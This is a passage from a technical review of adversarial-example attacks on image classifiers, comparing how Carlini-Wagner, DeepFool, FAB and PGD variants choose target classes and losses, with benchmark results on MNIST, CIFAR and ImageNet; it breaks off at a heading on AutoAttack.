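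The confidence parameter $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by $\kappa$. They used this to make adversarial examples that transfer to other models, and set it to zero when they wanted the smallest change. A positive $\kappa$ can alter which target is cheapest. For a linear classifier, the pairwise distance becomes

$$\frac{g_t(x) + \kappa}{\|v_t\|}$$

so as $\kappa$ grows, the starting gap matters less and the steepness of the target matters more.

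Carlini and Wagner chose this logit penalty after comparing seven penalties on MNIST. With random targets, it succeeded on every image with an average L2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also succeeded on every image but needed an average change of 4.35. An otherwise identical penalty that used the gap in probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of images, and on 18% when the target was the hardest class. Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which seems inconsistent with these success rates.

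Their explanation is that a constant $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. This is because, along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. For a penalty that required the target to reach a probability of 0.5, the average constant was about a million.

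### DeepFool and FAB

DeepFool, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, selects the target class by estimated distance. At each step, it uses a linear approximation to estimate the distance from the current image to the boundary with every other class, moves straight to the boundary that appears nearest, and repeats until the label changes. The target class can therefore change between steps. The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no guarantee that it finds the smallest change.

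The earlier example with the logit gap $1 - x - x^2$ illustrates the weakness. DeepFool steps to the estimated boundary at 1 and stops because the label has changed. With its usual overshoot, it reports a distance of 1.02, although the true distance is 0.62.

DeepFool was nevertheless a large advance in 2015. On a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, its average change was 3.0% of the image's L2 norm, and it took 0.22 seconds per image. An earlier optimisation attack by Szegedy and colleagues needed a 3.9% change and took over 7 seconds. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of equal size in every pixel, needed 13%, although measuring in L2 puts it at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel.

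Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's rule for choosing the class and added steps that bring the image back towards the original. Each iteration of their attack, FAB, works as follows:

1. Compute the linear distance estimate for every other class at the current image and select the smallest.
2. Find the nearest point on that estimated boundary twice, once from the current image and once from the original, respecting the limits on pixel values.
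3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, which favours the current image, and go slightly past the boundary.
4. If the label has changed, record the distance if it is the smallest so far, then return a tenth of the way to the original and continue.

If we use Croce and Hein's settings for small images and ignore the pixel limits, the first three iterations on the gap $1 - x - x^2$ give adversarial examples at $x = 1.05$, $0.645$ and $0.622$. The attack finishes with a short search along the line between its best result and the original input.

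The estimates in the first step are distances from the current image, not the original. Once the search is close to the boundary with one class, that class usually remains the nearest, even if another was closer to the starting point. Random restarts can lead the search to other classes. Croce and Hein start each restart at a random point whose distance from the original is half that of the best adversarial example so far.

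To choose among all classes, FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes a lot of computation and memory when there are many classes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the gradients contain about 150 million numbers per image, or 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a targeted version for ImageNet that follows one fixed boundary and needs only one gradient per step.

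### Projected gradient descent and its losses

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It usually starts from the original image or a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta\, \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k, y))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. The sign applies to L-infinity budgets, where every pixel takes an equal step. For L2 budgets, the attacker uses the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

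The choice of loss determines which class the attack approaches. Three common ones are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } -\ln F_y \qquad \text{margin: } \max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y \qquad \text{DLR: } \frac{\max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced DLR, the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The gradient of cross-entropy raises every wrong class in proportion to its probability, whereas the margin loss raises only the leading wrong class.

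The worked example with logits $A = 5$, $B = 4 + 0.5x_1$ and $C = 3 + 4x_2$ separates the three. The runner-up B is 2 units away and C only 0.5. Starting from (0, 0) with L2 steps, the first step points in these directions:

| Loss | Direction of first step | Direction after tripling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.93, 0.37) |
| Margin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DLR | (0.24, −0.97) | (0.24, −0.97) |

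Only changing the second input brings C closer. With a budget of 0.6 and small steps, the cross-entropy attack reaches C. The margin attack uses its whole budget on B and fails at (0.6, 0), where B is still at 4.3. The DLR attack moves away from C, because lowering the third logit enlarges the denominator and brings the negative ratio closer to zero.

All three losses are highest where the model outputs C, so the failures occur because the search does not reach those inputs. When the margin attack starts from a random point within the budget, C is already ahead of B at about a quarter of starting points, and those runs succeed. Targeting each wrong class in turn, as MultiTargeted does, removes this dependence on the starting point.

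The last column of the table shows the weakness of cross-entropy. Tripling the logits moves no decision boundary, but it turns the attack's first step away from C and towards B. Larger multiples push the true class's probability so close to 1 that the whole gradient is nearly zero. Eventually the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack stops moving.

DLR avoids this because it divides one difference of logits by another. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and a constant added to all logits cancels within each difference. The margin loss is not scale-invariant, since tripling the logits triples the loss. The sign of its gradient stays the same, however, so an L-infinity attack takes the same steps unless the numbers overflow or underflow.

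In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein report that PGD with cross-entropy left a CIFAR-10 defence with 90.2% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Dividing the defence's logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% on the original logits, because the logit gap and the gradients in its distance estimate scale together.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and ImageNet models trained to resist L-infinity changes. They used Auto-PGD, their version of PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Across all versions of PGD, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did on a single model, and never more than 5 points lower.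 On models trained for L2, the losses differed only slightly.

### Probability gaps against logit gaps

The probability gap failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but those tests left open whether it could work for fixed-budget attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a probability margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability.

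They derive its relation to the logit margin from two simpler losses, $-\ln F_y$, which pushes down the true class, and $\ln F_m$, which pulls up the leading wrong class $m$. The logit margin is their plain sum. The gradient of the probability margin is a weighted sum:

$$\nabla(F_m - F_y) = F_y \nabla(-\ln F_y) + F_m \nabla(\ln F_m)$$

While the true class is well ahead, the first term dominates and raises the scores of all the wrong classes. As the leading wrong class catches up, the weights become equal and the attack concentrates on that class. In the worked example, the first step points along (0.75, 0.66), between the directions for B and C. C soon overtakes B, and the attack reaches C within the budget of 0.6.

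Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 of the most robust models on RobustBench, with the usual L-infinity budgets and 100 steps. The table shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was, on average, with the probability margin than with the logit margin, first for Auto-PGD and then for a two-stage search. The two-stage search optimises only one of the two terms for the first 25 steps, then the full margin.

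| Dataset | Models | Gain with Auto-PGD | Gain with two-stage search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 1.37 | 0.27 |

The probability margin was the stronger loss on every model, and with Auto-PGD its advantage grew with the number of classes. This fits the explanation that it keeps more classes as candidates during the attack. Most of the advantage disappeared when both losses were used with a search that explored more, so the logit margin may do worse mainly because it makes the search settle on one class too early.

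The reversal from Carlini and Wagner's result probably has two causes. Their attack balances the penalty against the size of the change, so a tiny gradient stalls it, whereas PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the gradient's sign. Adversarially trained models also tend to give less extreme probabilities than ordinary ones. The probability margin changes when the logits are rescaled, and on a very confident model its gradient vanishes, as cross-entropy's does. We therefore can't infer from its results on robust models how well it would work against a defence that inflates the logits.

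### Matching a whole output distribution

Some attackers want to control more than the top label. An ordered top-$k$ attack specifies the $k$ highest-ranked classes and their order, which matters if a later part of a system uses, say, the five best guesses. Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, do this by writing down a complete set of desired probabilities $P$ and minimising the size of the change plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

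$$\text{KL}(F \,\|\, P) = \sum_i F_i \ln \frac{F_i}{P_i}$$

which is zero only when the model's probabilities $F$ match $P$ exactly. To construct $P$, they give the first target a logit of 10, lower it by 0.3 for each following target, and give all other classes logits of about 1 or less, depending on how similar their names are to those of the targets. For a single target among 1,000 classes, this asks for a probability of roughly 0.9 or higher. Merely crossing the boundary requires much less.

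They compared this with an extended version of Carlini and Wagner's penalty, using a ResNet-50 network and 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets. They ran both attacks with nine values of the constant and 1,000 steps for each value. The table gives the success rate and the average L2 size of the changes.

| Classes specified | KL divergence | Extended Carlini–Wagner penalty |
|---|---|---|
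| 1 | 100%, 0.47 | 100%, 0.52 |
| 2 | 100%, 0.70 | 100%, 0.91 |
| 5 | 100%, 1.35 | 100%, 2.16 |
| 10 | 98.4%, 3.45 | 64.5%, 5.99 |

Fixing ten ordered labels took a change about seven times as large as fixing one. It also took far more computation. With only 30 steps per value, the KL attack succeeded on 99.9% of images for one label, 80.7% for five and 0.16% for ten.

The size of the change needed also depends on which classes the attacker specifies. For five labels and the full 1,000 steps, Zhang and Wu needed an average change of 0.65 when they chose the five wrong classes with the highest scores on the unchanged image, and 1.47 for the five with the lowest. Choosing by the similarity of class names gave a smaller spread, from 1.05 for the most similar names to 1.39 for the least. Output scores therefore predicted the change needed better than name similarity did here, although averages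 over groups of five cannot identify the single class that needs the smallest change.

Requiring the attack to match a full distribution can also make the search harder. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants classes 2, 3 and 1 on top, in that order, when the model currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right order, but the extended Carlini–Wagner penalty does not preserve that order and may change it while pushing class 4 down. The KL loss has a similar problem and also constrains classes the attacker does not care about.

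Their alternative works on the features that enter the network's last layer. Because that layer is linear, the desired order of labels becomes a set of linear constraints on the features, and a quadratic program finds the nearest feature vector that satisfies them all. The attack then changes the image to move its features towards that vector. With 60 steps, this extended successful attacks from 10 ordered labels to 20, whereas Zhang and Wu's method often failed completely above 10.

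### Head-to-head results

Raw figures from the two families are not directly comparable. In Zhang and Wu's tests with a single label, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed images by an average of 0.52 in L2 and PGD by 14.2. This does not show that PGD needed a change 27 times as large, because PGD does not minimise the change within its L-infinity budget, which was 0.0625. PGD also moved the outputs much further, leaving the true class at an average rank of 306.5, compared with 2.6 after Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attacker who needs the true class to be far down the ranking may prefer the larger change.

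The usual summary statistics can also rank two attacks differently. Researchers normally report a success rate at one budget for fixed-budget attacks and a mean or median distance for minimum-norm attacks. Suppose one attack needs changes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 to succeed on three images, and another needs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The second has the lower median, but the first succeeds on more images at budgets of 0.25 and 0.6.

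Cinà and colleagues put both families on the same scale. For each fixed-budget attack, they searched for the smallest budget at which it succeeded on each image, which turns its result into a distance. Every attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of these on four ImageNet models, and took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image as the best known solution. An attack's score on a model is then

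$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is accuracy on unchanged images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best known solutions bring robust accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of robust accuracy up to that budget, for the attack and for the best known solutions. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the smallest known changes are 0.4 and 1. An attack that finds 0.5 and 1 has an area of 0.75 instead of 0.70, and scores 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

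The table lists the best score in each family, averaged over models. The L0 norm counts how many input values change.

| Dataset and norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD for L0, 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | PDPGD, 90.8% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% |
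| ImageNet, L0 | σ-zero, 99.8% | PGD for L0, 39.2% |
| ImageNet, L1 | PDPGD, 97.3% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | PDPGD, 98.2% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

Minimum-norm attacks are clearly better when the aim is to change few values, while fixed-budget attacks are better in L-infinity. The two are close in L1 and L2. Perhaps the most surprising result is that a fixed-budget attack finds small changes so well, though searching over budgets makes it slower. On ImageNet in L1, Auto-PGD took about three times as long as PDPGD for a slightly better score. DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, was among the worst on CIFAR-10, with 40.6% or less in L2.

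Targeted Auto-PGD aims at several classes in turn and keeps the smallest change. Within the same limit on passes, this raised the L-infinity score from 97.0% to 99.2% on ImageNet, but only from 97.5% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10. In L1, it lowered the score on both datasets. Each extra target leaves fewer passes for the others. Cinà and colleagues ran no other targeted attacks, so the scores measure how well an attack finds the input margin, not how much the input must change to reach a chosen class.

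Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between attack families. On ImageNet, one library's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in L2 and 97% in L-infinity, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The library defaulted to the DLR loss and the original code to cross-entropy, which may account for much of the difference.

The choice of loss affects how older comparisons should be read. In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets, with 100 restarts each. Average robust accuracy was 45.5% for FAB and 46.1% for PGD in L-infinity, 35.6% and 44.9% in L2, and 29.5% and 49.5% in L1. On Restricted ImageNet, which has only a few broad classes, PGD was slightly stronger in L-infinity and L2. FAB took 12,093 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against 31,900 for PGD in L-infinity or L2, mainly because PGD had to run separately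 for each of the five budgets. However, PGD used only the cross-entropy loss, and it was hindered by gradient masking in one MNIST model in L1 and L2.

Xie and colleagues' results on the 18 CIFAR models separate the effect of the loss from that of the attack family. FAB gave lower robust accuracy than PGD with cross-entropy on all 18. When PGD used the logit margin instead, it was usually ahead of FAB on CIFAR-10 and usually behind on CIFAR-100. The probability margin with the two-stage search beat FAB on all 18 models, by an average of 1.1 points. At a single L-infinity budget, a fixed-budget attack with a good loss is therefore the stronger choice, and much of FAB's earlier lead was due to the loss used in the attack it was compared with.

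## Experiments that attack every possible class

An attacker can find the target class that needs the smallest perturbation by attacking every class in turn and comparing the perturbation sizes. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2015 and 2019 on small networks without a working defence, so the figures are mainly a historical record. They are still the most direct evidence of how much the choice of target class matters.

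### The spread between the best and worst cases

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using every wrong class as a target. They report a best case (the easiest class for each image), an average case (a random class) and a worst case (the hardest class). For ImageNet, they used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. Their attacks reached the target every time. The table gives the average size of the change, which for L0 is the number of pixels changed.

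| Dataset | Norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
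| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The CIFAR-10 ratios are somewhat too high, because the roughly 20% of images that the network misclassifies count as zero in the best case. Without the zeros, the average best case in L2 would be about 0.21 and the ratio about 2.4. The MNIST network is 99.5% accurate, so this hardly affects its ratios.

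The ImageNet rows are harder to interpret. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of the 999 possible target classes. The sampled class that needs the smallest change ranks, on average, about tenth among all 999, so sampling makes the best-case change look larger than it is and the worst-case change look smaller. However, they label the outer columns of these results "untargeted" and "least likely". If the last column is for the least likely class, some other class may have needed a larger change.

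Perturbation size varies much more across target classes in L0 than in L-infinity. On ImageNet, this is partly because colour values are whole numbers, so no change can be smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004, and the best case is already at that limit.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation multiplied the average sum of the absolute logits by about 83, from 5.8 to 482. The average-case L2 change rose much less, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The ratio of worst to best case fell slightly, to 1.7 on MNIST and 2.6 on CIFAR-10. The distances between classes in the outputs therefore grew far more than the size of the change needed, and the spread of that change over the target classes stayed roughly the same.

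The closest recent equivalent is the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, which used larger images and mostly adversarially trained models. Converted to L2, their results imply that the hardest target class needed a change 16% to 37% larger than the average over all target classes. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the difference was 48% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. These figures don't establish that robust models have a narrower spread, because Carlini and Wagner picked the hardest class separately for each image, while the 2026 study picked one class for all images.

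### Which digits are hard to reach

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, broke their results down by pairs of original class and target class. Their attack on an MNIST network tries to change few pixels. For each pixel $i$, it computes a saliency score

$$S_i(x,t) = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

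if brightening the pixel raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the other logits. Otherwise the score is zero. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of pixels. It turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the scores and repeats, until the network outputs the target or the attack has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

They ran the attack on 30,000 images with all nine wrong digits as targets, 270,000 attempts in total. It succeeded in 97.10% of them, and the successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. The success rate varied with both the original digit and the target:

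| Role of the digit | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original class | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| Target class | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

The digit 1 was the hardest target, with the lowest success rates and the most changed pixels.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For difficult pairs, the attack had to change more pixels than usual to leave the original class, but about the usual number to then reach the target. They connect this to the network's greater confidence in some digits. That would explain why some digits are hard to start from, but not why 1 is generally a hard target.

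The average number of changed pixels makes hard pairs look too easy, because it leaves out failed attacks. Papernot and colleagues therefore defined the hardness of a pair, with original class $s$ and target $t$, as

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon$ is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels.

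For example, suppose three limits give success rates of 0%, 50% and 100%, with average changes of 1%, 2% and 4% of the pixels. The hardness is then 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 3%, or 2.25%. If another pair's success rate followed the same path but stopped at 50%, its hardness would be only 0.75%, and it would look easier. The measure is therefore reliable only if nearly every attack succeeds at the highest limit. Papernot and colleagues found that raising the limit above 14.5% produced few more successes, so their figures may understate the hardness of the most difficult pairs.

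### Predicting hardness before an attack

Hardness takes thousands of attacks to measure. Papernot and colleagues wanted a way to identify vulnerable images in advance, and after trying more complicated estimators, they settled on a simple count. They called it the adversarial distance of an image $x$ from a target class $t$:

$$A(x,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[S_i(x,t) > 0]$$

Here $M$ is the number of input features, which is 784 for an MNIST image, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the pixels that help the target when brightened. If 196 of the 784 pixels help, the adversarial distance is 0.75. A value close to 1 means that few pixels help, so the target should be hard to reach. The experiment used pairs of pixels for this count, as the attack does.

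The adversarial distance $A$ is based on a count of helpful pixels, and it measures neither the size of a perturbation nor a distance between outputs. Adding a positive constant to the target's logit narrows the logit gap and makes the target easier to reach, but it doesn't change any gradients, so $A$ stays the same. The count also doesn't reflect how much each pixel helps. Two targets with 196 helpful pixels each get the same score, even if the gradients for one are ten times as large. The linear distance estimate uses both the gap and the size of the gradients.

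To test the prediction, Papernot and colleagues averaged $A$ over 1,000 images for each pair of digits and compared the averages with the grid of hardness values. They judged the match good enough for predicting hardness, but gave no correlation coefficient. Because the comparison used averages for each pair, it does not show how well $A$ ranks the target classes for a single image. The result suggests that gradients alone carry some information about perturbation cost, but they did not compare $A$ with the logit gap, so it does not show whether gradients carry more information than the logits do.

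### Whether the cost is the same in reverse

In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) measured the L2 size of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack found for changing each MNIST digit's classification to each other digit. They call this size the "adversarial distance". They first attacked 100 images of each digit and averaged the distances. Repeating this for every network would have taken too much computation, so they then chose for each digit the image whose distances were closest to the average. Attacking these ten images gave similar distances between digits.

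For the standard version of their network, the 90 perturbation costs had a mean of 2.28 and ranged from 1.21 to 3.84, a ratio of 3.2. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's ratios, this ratio also reflects differences between the original images.

When they trained the same network 100 times, the mean perturbation cost had a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the smallest and largest costs had standard deviations of about 0.1. They also tried 27 settings for the network and its training, varying one at a time, and the ratio of largest to smallest cost stayed between 2.5 and 4.8. The spread is therefore not specific to one training run, but these summary figures don't show whether the same pairs of digits had low costs every time.

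Burkard and Lagesse expected similar classes, such as 3 and 8, to be easy to turn into each other, but they did not discuss whether both directions need equally large perturbations. The sizes can differ because the decision boundary may be closer to one class than to the other. Suppose that along one input dimension, the images of class P lie at 0, those of class Q lie at 4, and the boundary is at 1. Turning a P into a Q then takes a change of 1, while turning a Q into a P takes a change of 3.

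In Papernot and colleagues' results, the success rate between two digits depended on the direction of the attack. The digits 1 and 7 were easy to start from but hard to reach, while 0 and 8 were hard to start from but easy to reach. If the success rate for each pair were the same in both directions, any digit that was easy to start from would also be easy to reach.

The attack itself probably caused some of this asymmetry, because it could only turn pixels white. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classifies an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8. If Papernot and colleagues' network behaved similarly, adding white pixels would tend to move an image away from 1 and towards 8. Carlini and Wagner's attacks can also darken pixels. In their examples, which use one image of each digit, turning a 7 into a 6 produced the most visible change, although Papernot and colleagues had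 found 7 an easy digit to start from.

Attacks that change only one pixel are more symmetric. In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), the number of successful attacks on images of objects and animals was roughly the same in both directions for most pairs of classes. Ships were an exception for one network, where they were easy to turn into other classes but other classes were hard to turn into ships. The paper suggests that this can happen when a class occupies a long, thin region with its images close to the border. Two directions with equal success counts could still need changes of different sizes.

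### Why measured costs are only upper bounds

Attacking every class removes the need to guess which one needs the smallest perturbation, but the size measured for each class is still only an upper bound on the smallest that would work. Carlini and Wagner point out that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, and they start their search from several random points to make this less likely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' attack does not shrink the perturbation once the model outputs the target class.

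A weak attack can also exaggerate the spread. Carlini and Wagner ran the saliency-map attack on their own MNIST network and compared it with their L0 attack. The table gives the average number of pixels changed in successful attacks.

| Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| Saliency map from logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 9.0 |
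| Saliency map from probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 5.9 |

The saliency-map attack that used logits changed about 2.4 times as many pixels as necessary in the best case and at least 5.5 times as many in the worst. Much of the spread between the two cases therefore came from the attack's inefficiency on hard targets. The same may be true of Carlini and Wagner's L2 figures. When they compared penalties on MNIST, the penalty they later adopted gave mean L2 distances of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 in the best, average and worst cases, a worst-to-best ratio of 3.1. In their final results, the means were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, a ratio of 1.9. The extra starting points may account for part of the improvement.

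Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. An error of that size could not create a twofold spread, but it could easily swap the order of two classes that need perturbations of similar size. The class that appears to need the smallest perturbation may therefore not be the one that does.

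Finding the smallest perturbation that produces a target class is NP-hard, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) targeted all nine wrong labels for each of 10 MNIST images, measuring perturbation size in L1 and L-infinity. It started with the perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of small neural networks, to search for the smallest one. Even on these small images, Reluplex timed out in some cases.

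Without exact minimums, two successful attacks are not enough to prove which target class requires the larger perturbation. Each attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation size, so the ratio of the two sizes could be too high or too low. Proving this requires a guaranteed lower bound for the class that needs the larger perturbation, such as Hein and Andriushchenko's.

If the aim is only to find the input margin, the computation used to try every class could also be used to run the same attack again from new starting points. *Adversarial Frontiers* used an algorithm to divide 12,000 forward and backward passes per image between these options, based on results for 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The targeted runs could aim at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. They received 43% of the passes in L0 and 39% in L2, but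 none in L1 and less than 1% in L-infinity, where most of the computation went to random restarts.

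## Benchmark tests of which few classes to try

A targeted attack of 100 steps takes about 200 passes through the network, so attacking all 999 wrong classes for one ImageNet photograph would take about 200,000 passes. Evaluators commonly attack only nine classes, which takes about 1,800 passes. If all nine attacks fail, they count the photograph as robust, even if another class could be reached within the perturbation budget. Benchmark tests on robust models give a rough idea of how often this happens.

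### One target class per restart

Evaluators usually run PGD with several random restarts, using the same loss each time. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, changed the loss at each restart. Their attack, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn by maximising the logit difference $Z_t - Z_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $t$ the current target. The attack's overall goal is still untargeted, because any wrong output counts as a success.

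They motivate it with a classifier that has one input and three classes. To put numbers on the idea, suppose the true class is 0, the attacker can change the input by any $\delta$ from −1 to 1, and

$$Z_1 - Z_0 = -1 + 0.5\delta \qquad\qquad Z_2 - Z_0 = -1 - 2\delta$$

The margin loss equals whichever difference is larger. An attack that starts at a positive $\delta$ moves to $\delta = 1$, where class 1 is still 0.5 behind, and stops there. An attack that starts at a negative $\delta$ moves to $\delta = -1$, where class 2 is ahead by 1. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each wrong class and always succeeds. In a more extreme version of the example, the reachable class leads in only a small part of the permitted range, and two restarts with the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time.

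The argument extends to linear models with any number of inputs and classes. The margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, so gradient ascent can end at a point that is best for one class but not best overall. A single logit difference is linear, so ascent reaches its maximum if the set of permitted images is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as L2 and L-infinity budgets do). The largest of these maxima across the target classes is the largest possible margin loss. Gowal and colleagues therefore prove that MultiTargeted finds the best attack on a linear model with $C$ classes in $C - 1$ restarts. The proof also covers neural networks that are exactly linear within the budget.

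They then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes, drawing the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted. PGD failed only when just one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and in those cases it succeeded 92.39% of the time. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer of them were reachable. This matters for evaluating defences because a robust model should leave few classes within reach.

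### Gains on CIFAR-10 and a reversal on MNIST

Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks on public adversarially trained models, with equal numbers of gradient steps. TRADES, in the second row, is a variant of adversarial training.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
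| MNIST, adversarial training | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The comparison should, if anything, favour PGD, because its optimiser, loss and step size were tuned for each model while MultiTargeted's settings were fixed. Extra restarts helped PGD little on CIFAR-10. On the first model in the table, a single MultiTargeted run per target class was a stronger attack than hundreds of ordinary PGD restarts. On three of four CIFAR-10 models, targeting only the two wrong classes with the highest logits clearly beat PGD with the same amount of computation.

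On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to non-linearity. They argue that if a logit difference has many local maxima within the budget, one run per target is likely to get stuck, so restarts are a better use of the computation. To check, they collected the gradients of each logit at 100 random points around a test image and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. In a linear model, a logit's gradient is the same at every point, so only one singular value is non-zero. The CIFAR-10 models came close to this pattern. Two MNIST models were further from it, while a third, much smaller one was closer.

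| MNIST model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted, same computation | MultiTargeted, nine times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Their own, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Their own, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

MultiTargeted was the stronger attack only on the smaller, more linear model, as expected from the explanation. It roughly caught up on the other two models when given nine times the computation. Three models is a small sample, but the CIFAR-10 results fit the same pattern.

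A poor choice of targets can also rank defences incorrectly. The study's ImageNet models included a standard ResNet-152 and a variant with extra blocks that remove noise from the network's internal features. Their developers had trained both against attacks with random target classes, and found the denoising model more robust to such attacks. It was also more robust to ordinary untargeted PGD. Under MultiTargeted, the two models were equally robust at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising blocks reduce the number of reachable classes without protecting more images. Attacks with random targets would then fail more often, as would PGD with the margin loss, but an attacker who tries the right class would still succeed. They add that the earlier result is not necessarily wrong, since resisting a randomly chosen target is a different and easier task.

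### AutoAttack's nine targets

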